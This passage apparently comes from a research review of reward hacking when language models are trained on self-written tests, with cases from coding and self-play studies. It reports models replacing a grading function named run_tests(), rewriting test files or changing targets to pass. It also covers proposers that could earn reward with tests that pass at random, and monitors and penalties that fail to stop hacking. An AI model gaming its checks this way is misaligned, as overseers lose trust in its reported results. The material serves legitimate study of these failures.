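The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 200 steps on 992 problems. Each step used 256 attempts, 16 for each problem. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. Within about 80 to 100 steps, it discovered that it could replace the tests by defining its own `run_tests()`. By the end, about 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct but still defined `run_tests()`, so the model replaced the tests in about 93% of its answers.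 A model trained on the same problems without this loophole hacked in about 0% of its answers.

The very low starting rate is evidence that the model didn't simply misunderstand the note and think it had to supply the function. With a prompt that explained the function's purpose in more detail, the model still learned to hack, although the rate was only about 21%. That was a single run, so it is weak evidence about how much of the original 79% came from confusion.

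How quickly a model learns to hack depends on the details of training. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs, covering both this loophole and the one with visible example tests, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. They also counted some correct answers as hacks if `run_tests()` was too lenient, so their rates are not comparable with the original ones. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the 50% mark sooner. Models did reach it sooner with more attempts per problem, probably because a rare hack was more likely to appear and earn reward. Putting easy problems first also tended to speed up hacking. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct programs compete with the hacks.

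Changing the order of training problems can also delay hacking. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of the training process and used it to choose four promising orders. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The loophole was still there, so reordering only gives developers more time before they have to stop training or repair the environment.

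### Why withholding the reward is often not enough

Wong's team compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. A *penalty* lowers the reward of a flagged answer, while *screening* leaves the answer out of the update. With a perfect monitor, which had access to the real tests, the hacking rate stayed at about 0% under penalties but was 0.9% and slowly rising under screening. Screening removed every successful hack from the update, but correct answers that also defined `run_tests()` still earned full reward, so the model kept defining it.

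The size of the penalty matters too. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment but began with a model that was already hacking in about 24% of attempts. A passing answer received a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure received 0.5. The table shows a group of 16 attempts containing four hacks and twelve ordinary failures. The last two columns show each reward minus the group's average, which sets the direction of the update.

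| Reward for each hack | Group average | Hacks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (undetected) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (treated as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (penalised) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Scoring a hack as a failure teaches the model nothing in this group, because all the rewards are equal. A reward of −2.5 exactly reverses the original push toward hacking. Li and colleagues tested both approaches, checking every passing answer against the real tests to find hacks. Hacks still made up 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% of attempts near the end of three runs when they earned 0.5, but they disappeared when they earned −2.5.

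The penalty for hacking must be larger when the monitor is unreliable. Suppose the monitor catches a hack with probability d, and a caught hack gets a reward of c. The average reward for hacking is then dc + 3.5(1 − d), which must be below 0.5 to make hacking worse than an ordinary failure. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the average is 0.8, so hacking is still rewarded more than an ordinary failure. Wong's team saw this in one run with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. Lowering c to −0.5 would bring the average down to −0.1, but it would also penalize innocent answers more heavily when the monitor flagged them.

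Real tests can be too expensive to run on every attempt, so Li and colleagues also tried checking only a third of the answers that passed. With random checks and a reward of −2.5 for caught hacks, the average reward for hacking was still about 1.5 by the same formula. Near the end of training, 46% to 56% of attempts were hacks, close to the 53% without checks. Checking whole groups in random order did little better.

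Starting the checks with the groups that had the fewest passing answers brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. A hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass. After division by the standard deviation, a lone undetected hack among 15 failures scores +3.75, while each of twelve passing answers in a group of 16 scores +0.56. Checking a fifth of the passing answers in this order was enough, but a tenth was not. The training runs lasted only 40 steps, so they do not show whether hacking would return later.

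Wong's team also tested monitors that did not use the real tests. One was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A penalty based on the probe held the rate of hacking at about 0%, even though only 80% of the probe's classifications were correct. A language model judge did worse. It caught most hacks but also flagged many answers that were not hacks, so penalties based on it reduced hacking but also slowed learning. When the judge was used for screening, two of the three runs ended in hacking.

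The experiments also tested *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, in the hope that the behaviour will stop once the instruction is removed. The results varied widely, and in some runs the model learned to hack almost completely.

### Authorship by design and by loophole

Another environment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), shows how loopholes differ. A model must combine several numbers to reach a target. It gets one file that states the problem and another that tests the answer, and it can rewrite either. The table compares the three environments.

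| | DeepMind's coding task | `run_tests` loophole | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model gains control | The prompt asks for tests | It replaces a function that the prompt names | It edits a file that it was given |
| Who checks the tests | A judge, for validity and correctness | Nobody | Nobody |
| When the model writes the tests | One step before the code | In the same answer as the code | In the same answer as the solution |
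| Typical hack | Ten copies of a correct but trivial test | A function that accepts wrong code | A test that always passes, or a changed target |

MONA helps only in the first of these environments. It separates the reward for the tests from the reward for the code, which requires the model to write them in separate steps. In the other two environments, one reward covers the whole answer, so the hacks are single-step by the paper's definition. A designer could split the answer into two steps, but one who knew about the loophole would do better to close it, for example by loading the real `run_tests()` after the model's code.

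The two kinds of authorship also leave different evidence. An answer that defines `run_tests()` is suspicious even when its code is correct, and a simple text search could find it. That search would not help in the DeepMind task, because the prompt asks for tests.

A model also has to find a loophole before training can reinforce it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their task with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. Hacks appeared in 1.2% of these examples because the researchers had kept every example that passed its test. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked in over 96% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B still did not hack.

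The examples also influenced which hack the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test file so that any answer passed, as some of the examples had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had learned to hack without examples, left the tests alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. When a training scheme asks the model to write its own tests, the model does not have to discover that it can change how it is graded. Every attempt includes tests it wrote, from the first training step, and training can favour weaker tests as soon as some are weaker than others.

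## Scoring a model's code and tests against each other

In the DeepMind experiment, each set of tests judged one program, so a pass could mean that the program was correct or that the tests were easy. A designer can learn more from the same model by sampling many programs and many tests for one problem and running every program on every test. The results form an *execution table*. The designer can fill it in without knowing which programs or tests are correct, and the pattern of passes gives some evidence about both.

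Suppose a model writes four programs and five tests for the median task. Programs A and B are correct, C returns the lower of the two middle numbers when the length is even, and D returns the mean. The last two tests expect the wrong value because the model made the same mistake in them as in C.

| Program | [3, 1, 2] → 2 | [1, 2, 9] → 2 | [1, 3, 2, 5] → 2.5 | [1, 3, 2, 5] → 2 | [4, 8] → 4 | Passes |
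|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| B (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| C (lower middle) | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 4 |
| D (mean) | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | 1 |

The simplest rule picks the program that passes the most tests, which here is C. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also counts how many programs agree. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. A and B score 2 × 3 = 6, C scores 1 × 4 = 4 and D scores 1, so the rule picks A or B.

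This works because A and B agree and the wrong programs make different mistakes. If D had made the same mistake as C, the two would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and beaten the correct programs. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the model samples programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs seldom behave alike.

CodeT only chooses among finished programs, so the model gains nothing from easy tests. The prompt for writing tests contains a placeholder where the function body would be, so the model cannot tailor a test to a program. The tests can still be weak or contain the same errors as the programs.

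### How much agreement helps

Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem from one of OpenAI's Codex models. A randomly chosen program was correct 47.0% of the time, and CodeT's choice was correct 65.8% of the time. Grouping the programs by their outputs and ignoring the tests' expected values gave 55.1%, so agreement among programs accounts for a little under half of the gain and the tests for the rest. On competition-level problems, where the model rarely wrote a correct program, CodeT raised the success rate only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

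One HumanEval problem is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 tests, while the group of 61 correct programs passed 218. Choosing the program that passed the most tests would have picked a wrong one, but CodeT's rule scored the correct group about twice as high.

The rule can fail when many programs share the same mistake. On 53 of 164 problems, a weaker Codex model wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. The researchers attributed 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description. In one ambiguous problem, the model had to add the "first index value, last index value" of a list. Four programs that added up the whole list outranked three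 that correctly added only the first and last numbers.

Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if it rejects the reference solution but accepts at least one of the generated programs. Models that wrote fewer toxic tests gained more from CodeT. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same kind of agreement to the tests themselves and keeps only those that the consensus supports.

### When more tests make the choice worse

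Wang and colleagues worked out when counting passes can be trusted, as part of their work on CURE. Their analysis uses three quantities:

- p_u is the share of tests that are correct.
- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Suppose a correct program and a wrong program both run on a randomly drawn test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is correct and the rival fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the rival passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

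μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

Over m independent tests, the total lead tends towards mμ. As the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative.

The next table works through two invented cases.

| | Demanding tests | Permissive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that are correct (p_u) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Wrong program passes a correct test (p_01) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
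| Wrong program passes a wrong test (p_00) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Correct program gains a point | 0.42 | 0.045 |
| Wrong program gains a point | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| μ | 0.34 | −0.015 |
| Share of correct tests needed for a positive μ | 22% | 92% |

With sixteen of the demanding tests, the correct program would score higher about 97.5% of the time, even though four in ten of those tests are wrong. That would fall to about 7% with 1,000 of the permissive tests, nine in ten of which are correct. The correct permissive tests almost always give both programs the same result, so the few wrong tests determine which one scores higher.

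The last row comes from rearranging μ > 0 into p_u > p_00/(1 − p_01 + p_00). *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold in slightly different notation. Weak tests raise this threshold by increasing p_01, and shared errors raise it by increasing p_00.

Independent mistakes keep p_00 low, but p_00 is an average, so it can be low even when a particular wrong program passes many wrong tests. If a model often takes the lower of the two middle numbers as the median of an even-length list, a program with that mistake will pass nearly all the tests with the same mistake, even if other wrong programs fail them.

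Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, found that choosing programs by a model's own tests could lower accuracy. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write several programs for each MBPP problem and ranked them by the model's own tests. Even with the best method for writing tests, the reference program passed every test in only 31.4% of the test sets. The top-ranked programs were correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% when the model wrote just one program. Some of the drop may be because the single program came from always choosing the most probable next piece of text, while the candidates came from random sampling.

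### Rewarding tests for telling programs apart

CURE trains a model to write tests with a high μ. For each problem, the model writes sixteen programs and sixteen tests. A program counts as correct if it passes every reference test. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, that test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

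Suppose six of the sixteen programs are correct. The table compares CURE's reward with the simpler one that Wang and colleagues reject, which gives a test a score of 1 if all the correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and demanding | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | +7 | 1 |
| Correct but trivial | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
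| Wrong, and no program passes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, and four programs share its mistake | 0 of 6 | 4 of 10 | −4 | 0 |

The simpler reward encourages trivial tests. It also treats the last two tests alike, although only the final one can raise a wrong program's ranking. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters for 100 steps under each reward. Under the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. Under CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. By the formula above, the share of tests that must be correct for μ to be positive falls from about 20% to 13%.

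CURE's reward needs both correct and incorrect programs. If all sixteen programs are correct, every test gets a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing about testing from that problem.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for 350 steps on about 4,500 problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. When the model used its own tests to choose among sixteen programs, the accuracy of its choices rose by 9.0 points. That gain was measured in one run per benchmark, so its margin of error is unknown. The larger model improved most on problems from the competition site Codeforces, where the accuracy of its chosen programs rose from 12.5% to 25.9%.

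These gains don't show that a model can safely train on its own tests, because only the reference tests determine the reward for CURE's programs. Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately what information a system uses in training, generation and evaluation, because a label such as "code-free" can hide a reference program used in training. Such a record for CURE would show that it relies on outside tests during training and on self-written tests only after training.

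Wang and colleagues also used a trained 4-billion-parameter model to write the tests for training a second model. Over 150 steps, the second model improved about as much as it did with reference tests. Only the second model was rewarded for passing the tests, and the first had learned to write tests with the help of reference tests.

Hu and colleagues counted the different inputs in each model's tests and found relatively few for the 14-billion-parameter CURE model, even though most of its tests were correct. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the tests more accurate but less varied.

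### Breaking false agreement without reference tests

CoSPlay tries to improve the execution table while the model is in use, without further training or any reference tests. The model first lists several ways to solve the problem and how each might go wrong. It turns these failures into test inputs and adds some random inputs. The model then works out the expected output for each input four times, and the software keeps the test only if at least three answers match. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can discard useful tests, because the expected outputs for the most revealing inputs are often the hardest to work out.

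The model then has sixteen programs and sixteen tests, which it revises in up to five rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Replace any program that fails every test.
2. Find the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass. Show the model this test and the programs that pass it, and ask for a new test that avoids the same suspicious agreement.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass. Ask the model to repair the programs that fail it.
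4. Replace any test that either all programs or no programs pass.

Step 2 is meant to break false agreement. In the median table, program C passes both wrong tests and no other program passes either, so the method would replace one of them. Step 3 would then use the test [1, 2, 9] → 2, which A, B and C pass, to repair the program that returns the mean. If several programs are still tied for the most passes after the last round, the software runs them on random inputs and chooses from the largest group whose outputs match.

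The same steps can make the code and tests worse if most of the programs share a mistake. Suppose A were correct but B, C and D all returned the lower middle number. Only A would pass the correct test that expects 2.5, so step 2 would replace that test. Step 3 would then choose one of the wrong tests, because three of the four programs pass it, and ask the model to repair A even though A is correct. Hu and colleagues assume only that the least supported test is the most likely to reflect false agreement, not that it is wrong. They also warn that if the model is too weak for the problems, its pass counts no longer track correctness and the method can fail to improve the results.

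On four benchmarks, CoSPlay raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%, its share of correct programs from 19.0% to 23.3%, and the accuracy of the chosen program from 22.1% to 33.2%. The 7-billion-parameter CURE model scored about the same, at 32.9%. CodeT's rule, applied to the original programs and tests, reached only 22.9%, because agreement adds little when so few of the tests are correct.

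Much of the improvement came before the model revised anything. In a smaller comparison without the four-answer filter or any revision, writing tests from likely failures raised the share of correct tests from 12.5% to 37.2%. Leaving out the search for likely failures lowered the final accuracy most, though leaving out step 2 also lowered it.

Stronger models gained less on average. CoSPlay raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 65.7% to 68.2% and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 53.8% to 55.3%, although DeepSeek's score on the Codeforces problems rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that when nearly all the programs and tests are already good, replacing the least supported ones mostly adds random variation.

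### What anchors the training

Training a model on agreement between its programs and tests can reinforce whatever produces that agreement, a risk that doesn't arise when choosing among finished programs, because the model stays the same. Three other systems train one model to write both programs and tests, but differ greatly in how much they rely on outside answers. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses both reference tests and reference programs. Lin and colleagues use neither in Sol-Ver, the training method they built after seeing how poor their model's tests were. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes reinforcement learning supervised only by the results of running the model's programs and tests against each other.

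| System | Outside answers used in training | What counts in a program's favour | What counts in a test's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Reference tests | Passing the reference tests | Separating programs that pass the reference tests from those that fail |
| ReVeal | Reference tests and programs | Passing the reference tests | Agreeing with the reference program, and helping to improve the next program |
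| Sol-Ver | None | Passing all of the model's own tests | Matching the model's most common answer, and having a program that passes the whole set |
| ZeroCoder | None | Results on the model's own tests | Results on the model's own programs |

In ReVeal, the model writes a program, tests it, reads the results and tries again. During training, the software runs a generated test on the model's program only if the reference program passes that test. The reward for a set of tests is the share that the reference program passes, which is close to the reward Wang and colleagues reject. However, the model also gets credit at the testing step if its next program passes more of the reference tests. Trivial tests would earn the full reward for correctness but would seldom earn this extra credit, because they would seldom help the model find a fault.

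Jin and colleagues also wanted to stop the model from writing trivial programs to make testing easier, so they kept the test reward within the testing step. The added reward for writing a program then depends only on the program's quality. This resembles MONA's separation of rewards, although a reward for the final program still reaches all the earlier steps.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, a ReVeal model with 32 billion parameters solved 36.9% of problems on the first attempt and 42.4% after 19 rounds of testing and revision using only its own tests. Revision corrected 10.56% of the wrong programs and broke 0.18% of the correct ones. The step-by-step rewards seem to explain little of these results. In a comparison with another starting model, training with them led to 38.0% of problems solved, against 37.5% with a reward based on the outcome alone.

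Sol-Ver has no reference answers, so it relies on strict rules for choosing its training examples. The model also writes the problems, inspired by snippets of existing code. For each test input, it generates several expected outputs and keeps the most common one. If at least one program passes all the tests for a problem, Sol-Ver treats that program and those tests as correct. In the first round, only 45% of problems had such a program. Lin and colleagues then train the model to imitate these examples and to prefer them to rejected programs and expected outputs.

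Lin and colleagues select tests with varied expected outputs so that a program can't pass by always returning the same value. They also choose inputs that exercise different branches of the program. These rules directly address weak tests, but a wrong program can still pass if the most common answer reflects the same misunderstanding.

After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of MBPP problems, up from 38.6%, and 27.2% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 18.2%. Most of the LiveCodeBench gain came in the first round. The share of correct expected outputs in its tests on LiveCodeBench rose from 20.1% to 41.5%, but the rate at which its tests accepted programs known to be faulty fell only from 20.8% to 18.6%.

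When Lin and colleagues relaxed the selection rule to accept preferred programs that had passed at least one test instead of all of them, they had about twice as many training pairs. But the trained model solved only 36.0% of MBPP problems, fewer than before training and below the 40.8% it reached under the strict rule.

Sol-Ver also ran for only three rounds, which is a short trial given that the tests in the DeepMind experiment took about 500 training steps to become clearly trivial. Reinforcement learning on agreement alone, as in ZeroCoder, puts more continuous pressure on the tests. A falling rate of disagreement could then mean that the programs and tests are improving, that the tests are getting easier, or that both contain the same mistakes. Held-out tests can distinguish these possibilities even if the designer uses them only to monitor training.

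## Agents that invent tasks and the tests that define success

In Sol-Ver, the model wrote programming problems as well as programs and tests. Other researchers use *self-play*, in which a *proposer* creates a task and a test for success, and a *solver* attempts the task. Often one model plays both roles under different instructions. Because the proposer writes the test, it partly controls what counts as success. The game-playing program AlphaZero also learned chess and Go through self-play, but neither player could change the rules for winning.

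If the proposer shared the solver's reward, it could earn more by inventing easy tasks. Designers therefore usually reward it for tasks that the solver sometimes fails. This removes the advantage of writing lax tests, but it can reward the proposer for tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the solver's skill.

### Bugs planted in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in existing software projects and to repair them. To plant a bug, the model received an isolated copy of a project with everything needed to run it. It had to find out how to run the project's tests, break some of the code, and weaken the tests so that they missed some of the damage.

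Suppose a project has a `median` function and a test that includes the line `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2.5`. The proposer submits five files, two of which are *patches*, or lists of lines to add and remove.

| File | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bug patch | Breaks the code | Make `median` return the lower of the two middle numbers |
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests | Run the tests for `median` |
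| Test parser | Turns the raw output into a pass or fail for each test | Report which `median` tests passed |
| List of test files | Names the files that the software restores before scoring | The file that tests `median` |
| Test-weakening patch | Hides the bug by deleting or loosening tests | Delete the line that expects 2.5 |

The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests. The software deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. The solver's specification is the test-weakening patch in reverse, which in the example adds back the line that expects 2.5. The solver receives a fixed message that somebody is improving the tests in this way and that it should make the code pass them.

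To score a repair, the software applies it to the broken code, restores the listed test files to their original versions, and runs the script and the parser. Restoring the files means the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become the starting point for another task, but the researchers stop after one such extension.

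### Checks on the proposed task

Before the solver sees a task, the software checks that:

1. every listed test file exists in the original project, and the list includes every file that the test-weakening patch changes;
2. the parser produces a result for each test;
3. enough tests pass on the original code;
4. the bug patch changes enough code files;
5. enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place;
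6. some of the failing tests pass after the weakening;
7. every file in the bug patch contributes to the bug.

The last check is *inverse mutation testing*. Ordinary mutation testing plants faults in correct code to measure how many the tests catch. Here the software starts with the broken code, restores one file at a time, and requires each restoration to make at least one failing test pass. This prevents the proposer from padding a small bug with irrelevant changes. It also rules out bugs where no failing test passes until the solver repairs two files together.

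The first check makes the scheme depend on tests written by people. The test files must already exist, although Wei and colleagues describe their method as needing no prior knowledge of a project's tests. The proposer chooses which tests to run and which behaviour to break, but it can't make a wrong expected value part of the final score. The original code also shows that a correct solution exists.

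The tests may still be weak. Since the solver sees the deleted assertions, it could write a function that returns 2.5 for that one list. Wei and colleagues did not observe this kind of overfitting, but they recommend hiding some of the tests in future versions.

### A reward for tasks of the right difficulty

The solver normally makes eight attempts at each bug, and the *solve rate* s is the share that succeed. The proposer's reward is

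- −1 if the task fails a check;
- −α if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise.

The researchers set α to 0.8, so the last line becomes 1 − 1.8s. A solve rate of 0.2 gives a reward of 0.64, and a solve rate of 0.8 gives −0.44. The reward is negative whenever the solver succeeds in more than about 56% of its attempts, and it is −0.8 for a trivial bug that the solver always repairs. Training therefore favours harder bugs, provided that the solver sometimes repairs them.

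The formula might seem to encourage bugs that are almost impossible to repair. However, eight attempts often can't distinguish such a bug from one that really is impossible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time and the proposer gets −0.8. For a bug with a true chance of success p, the expected reward is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸].

The term (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that every attempt fails. R is −0.68 at p = 0.01, 0.34 at p = 0.2 and 0.09 at p = 0.5. It peaks at 0.37 when p is about 0.26, close to the "around 0.2" that Wei and colleagues give.

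### Earning the reward without making useful bugs

The proposer could earn the highest expected reward without creating a real task, by writing a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. The solver could do nothing to improve its chances of passing such a test.

Wei and colleagues show how this strategy could survive several obvious defences. If the designer requires the test to give the same result each time, the test can calculate its "random" number from the text of the current code, so that the result changes only when the code does. If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for it. If the proposer can't change the tests at all, it can put the random failure in the program and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

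Restoring the original test files blocks the simplest version. But the proposer also writes the test script and the parser, so in principle it could put a similar rule there.

A proposer could also keep making one narrow kind of task harder. For example, it could set multiplication problems with longer and longer numbers, adjusting the length until the solver succeeds at the desired rate. The tests would be correct and the difficulty ideal, but the solver would practise only multiplication.

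Both strategies are theoretical. To keep a proposer away from them, Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on many real projects and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They therefore advise against training it all the way to its best strategy, unlike in chess, where a stronger opponent provides better practice.

### Results of the bug-planting scheme

The starting model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro. The skill therefore carried over from self-play tasks specified only by tests to benchmark problems described in ordinary language.

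The researchers also trained the same model on the same projects with issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. Self-play scored higher on both benchmarks throughout the 150 training steps. Both methods depended on existing tests, so the comparison mainly concerns who chose the tasks and doesn't show whether a model can do without human tests. When the researchers tried to extend training, it became unstable and produced gibberish.

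How much the solver improved depended on the proposer's instructions. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the proposer settled on superficial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver improved least. The solver improved more when the prompt asked the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when some prompts asked for this and others asked the proposer to undo past changes from the project's history.

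The solve-rate reward seems to have done little to keep the tasks useful. In another comparison, the proposer earned 1 for passing the checks and −1 for failing them, regardless of how the solver performed, and the results were almost as good. Wei and colleagues suggest that one noisy number per bug gives the proposer too little information about what made the bug hard. The checks, the prompts and the real projects probably did more to prevent trivial tasks.

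Training the bug-planting and bug-repairing roles together helped. A model trained only to plant bugs became worse at repairing software, and a model trained only to repair bugs from earlier runs improved less than one trained in both roles through self-play.

### Letting an interpreter supply the answer

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes and solves small puzzles about Python programs, without needing existing tests. For most tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then sees the program with either the input or the output and has to supply the other.

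The proposer doesn't write the answers, so it can't get them wrong. The correct answer is whatever the program returns, so even a faulty program makes a valid puzzle. If a function called `median` returns 2 for [1, 3, 2, 5], then 2 is the correct answer, even if the programmer intended it to return the true median, 2.5.

The remaining filters require the program to run without an error and return something, avoid packages listed as unsafe, and give the same output on two runs. Two runs won't catch every random program, since one that returns either of two values with equal probability would pass half the time.

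In a third kind of task, the solver writes a program from a short description and examples of inputs and outputs. It sees half of the examples, and the software tests the program on the other half to discourage hard-coded answers. The proposer also writes the description, which nobody checks, so the proposer could write "median" when the examples come from a function that returns the lower of the two middle numbers.

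A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparison model trained on human-prepared problems. Llama 3.1 8B, however, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-prepared mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues also object that a model can't learn from the interpreter alone what real software projects contain.

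### Letting the solver vote on the answer

Running code can't settle most questions posed in words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model and trains one, the proposer, to write mathematics questions and the other, the solver, to answer them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, even though the proposer's prompt also asks for an answer. The solver then earns a reward of 1 for matching that label and 0 otherwise.

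The proposer's main reward is 1 − 2|a − ½| minus a penalty for repetitive questions, where a is the share of answers that match the label. The table compares this reward with the other two, which use the solve rate as the share.

| Share of attempts | Self-play SWE-RL | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.44 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
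| 1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero rewards a question most when half of the solver's answers agree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that this measures only how uncertain the solver is. An ambiguous question can produce the same split as a difficult one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

To remove questions that are too easy or too unclear, R-Zero keeps only those for which three to seven of ten answers match the most common one. Without this filter, the average score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter doesn't check whether the most common answer is correct. In the mathematics study described earlier, many wrong answer keys did little harm because the model's wrong answers rarely matched them. In R-Zero, however, a wrong label would reward at least three wrong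 answers, because every label it keeps matches at least three of the ten.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels and found that their accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the questions became harder. When checked with Gemini, accuracy fell from 71% to 49%. The 4-billion-parameter solver still improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks during those rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline, because a smaller model began to deteriorate when about 71% of its labels were correct. The researchers suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduced variety or amplified the model's biases.

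Using a single model to both write and answer the questions gave worse results. Its score peaked after one round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct, compared with 49% for the two-model version. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that answers its own questions is overconfident. Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL also use one model, but they use the interpreter or the project's tests to determine whether its answers are right.

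### Letting the agent write the checking function

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) gave the agent that proposes tasks more control over how success is measured. The agent explores an environment, such as a simulated shop's database, and writes an instruction together with a *verification function* that tests whether a later attempt succeeded. If the instruction is to cancel an order, the function can check that the database lists the order as cancelled.

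The agent also writes an example solution and three failure cases, which are attempts that the function should reject. When the researchers required only that the function run, 47.7% of the tasks remained. Also requiring the example solution to pass left 9.5%, and further requiring all the failure cases to fail left 5.2%.

One of the researchers inspected 50 attempts under each set of filters. Filtering with the example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of false passes, such as returning an order when the customer had asked for an exchange. Lenient functions are more likely to survive this filter because they accept almost any example. If 10% of functions accepted everything and the rest accepted the agent's example only 10% of the time, lenient functions would make up 53% of those that survived. This can happen without any reward for leniency. The proposer in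 these experiments was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that received no further training.

Adding the failure cases removed all the false passes in the sample, although 50 attempts are too few to rule out a false-pass rate of several per cent. Many attempts still failed because the instructions left out necessary information, such as which order to return. Running the code couldn't reveal these omissions, because the example solution already contained the missing details.

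After the model was trained on its successful attempts at 800 of these tasks per environment, its average success rate on existing tests in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. A method in which the same model proposed tasks without exploring and judged the attempts itself reached 12.9%.

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which language models write tasks for web agents and programs that check the results. Such programs make scoring consistent, but a lenient one will accept the same bad work every time. Failure cases written to test the program help only if they include the mistakes that later attempts make, and an agent may overlook the same mistake in both the program and the failure cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests for this by letting an agent check its draft program only against its own examples, then running the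 finished program on cases the agent never saw.

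## Checklists and rubrics a model writes for itself

A program can check whether a database lists an order as cancelled, but not whether medical advice is complete or an essay is clear. For such tasks, designers often compute the reward from a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion a weight and had a language model judge whether the response met it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

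R = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).

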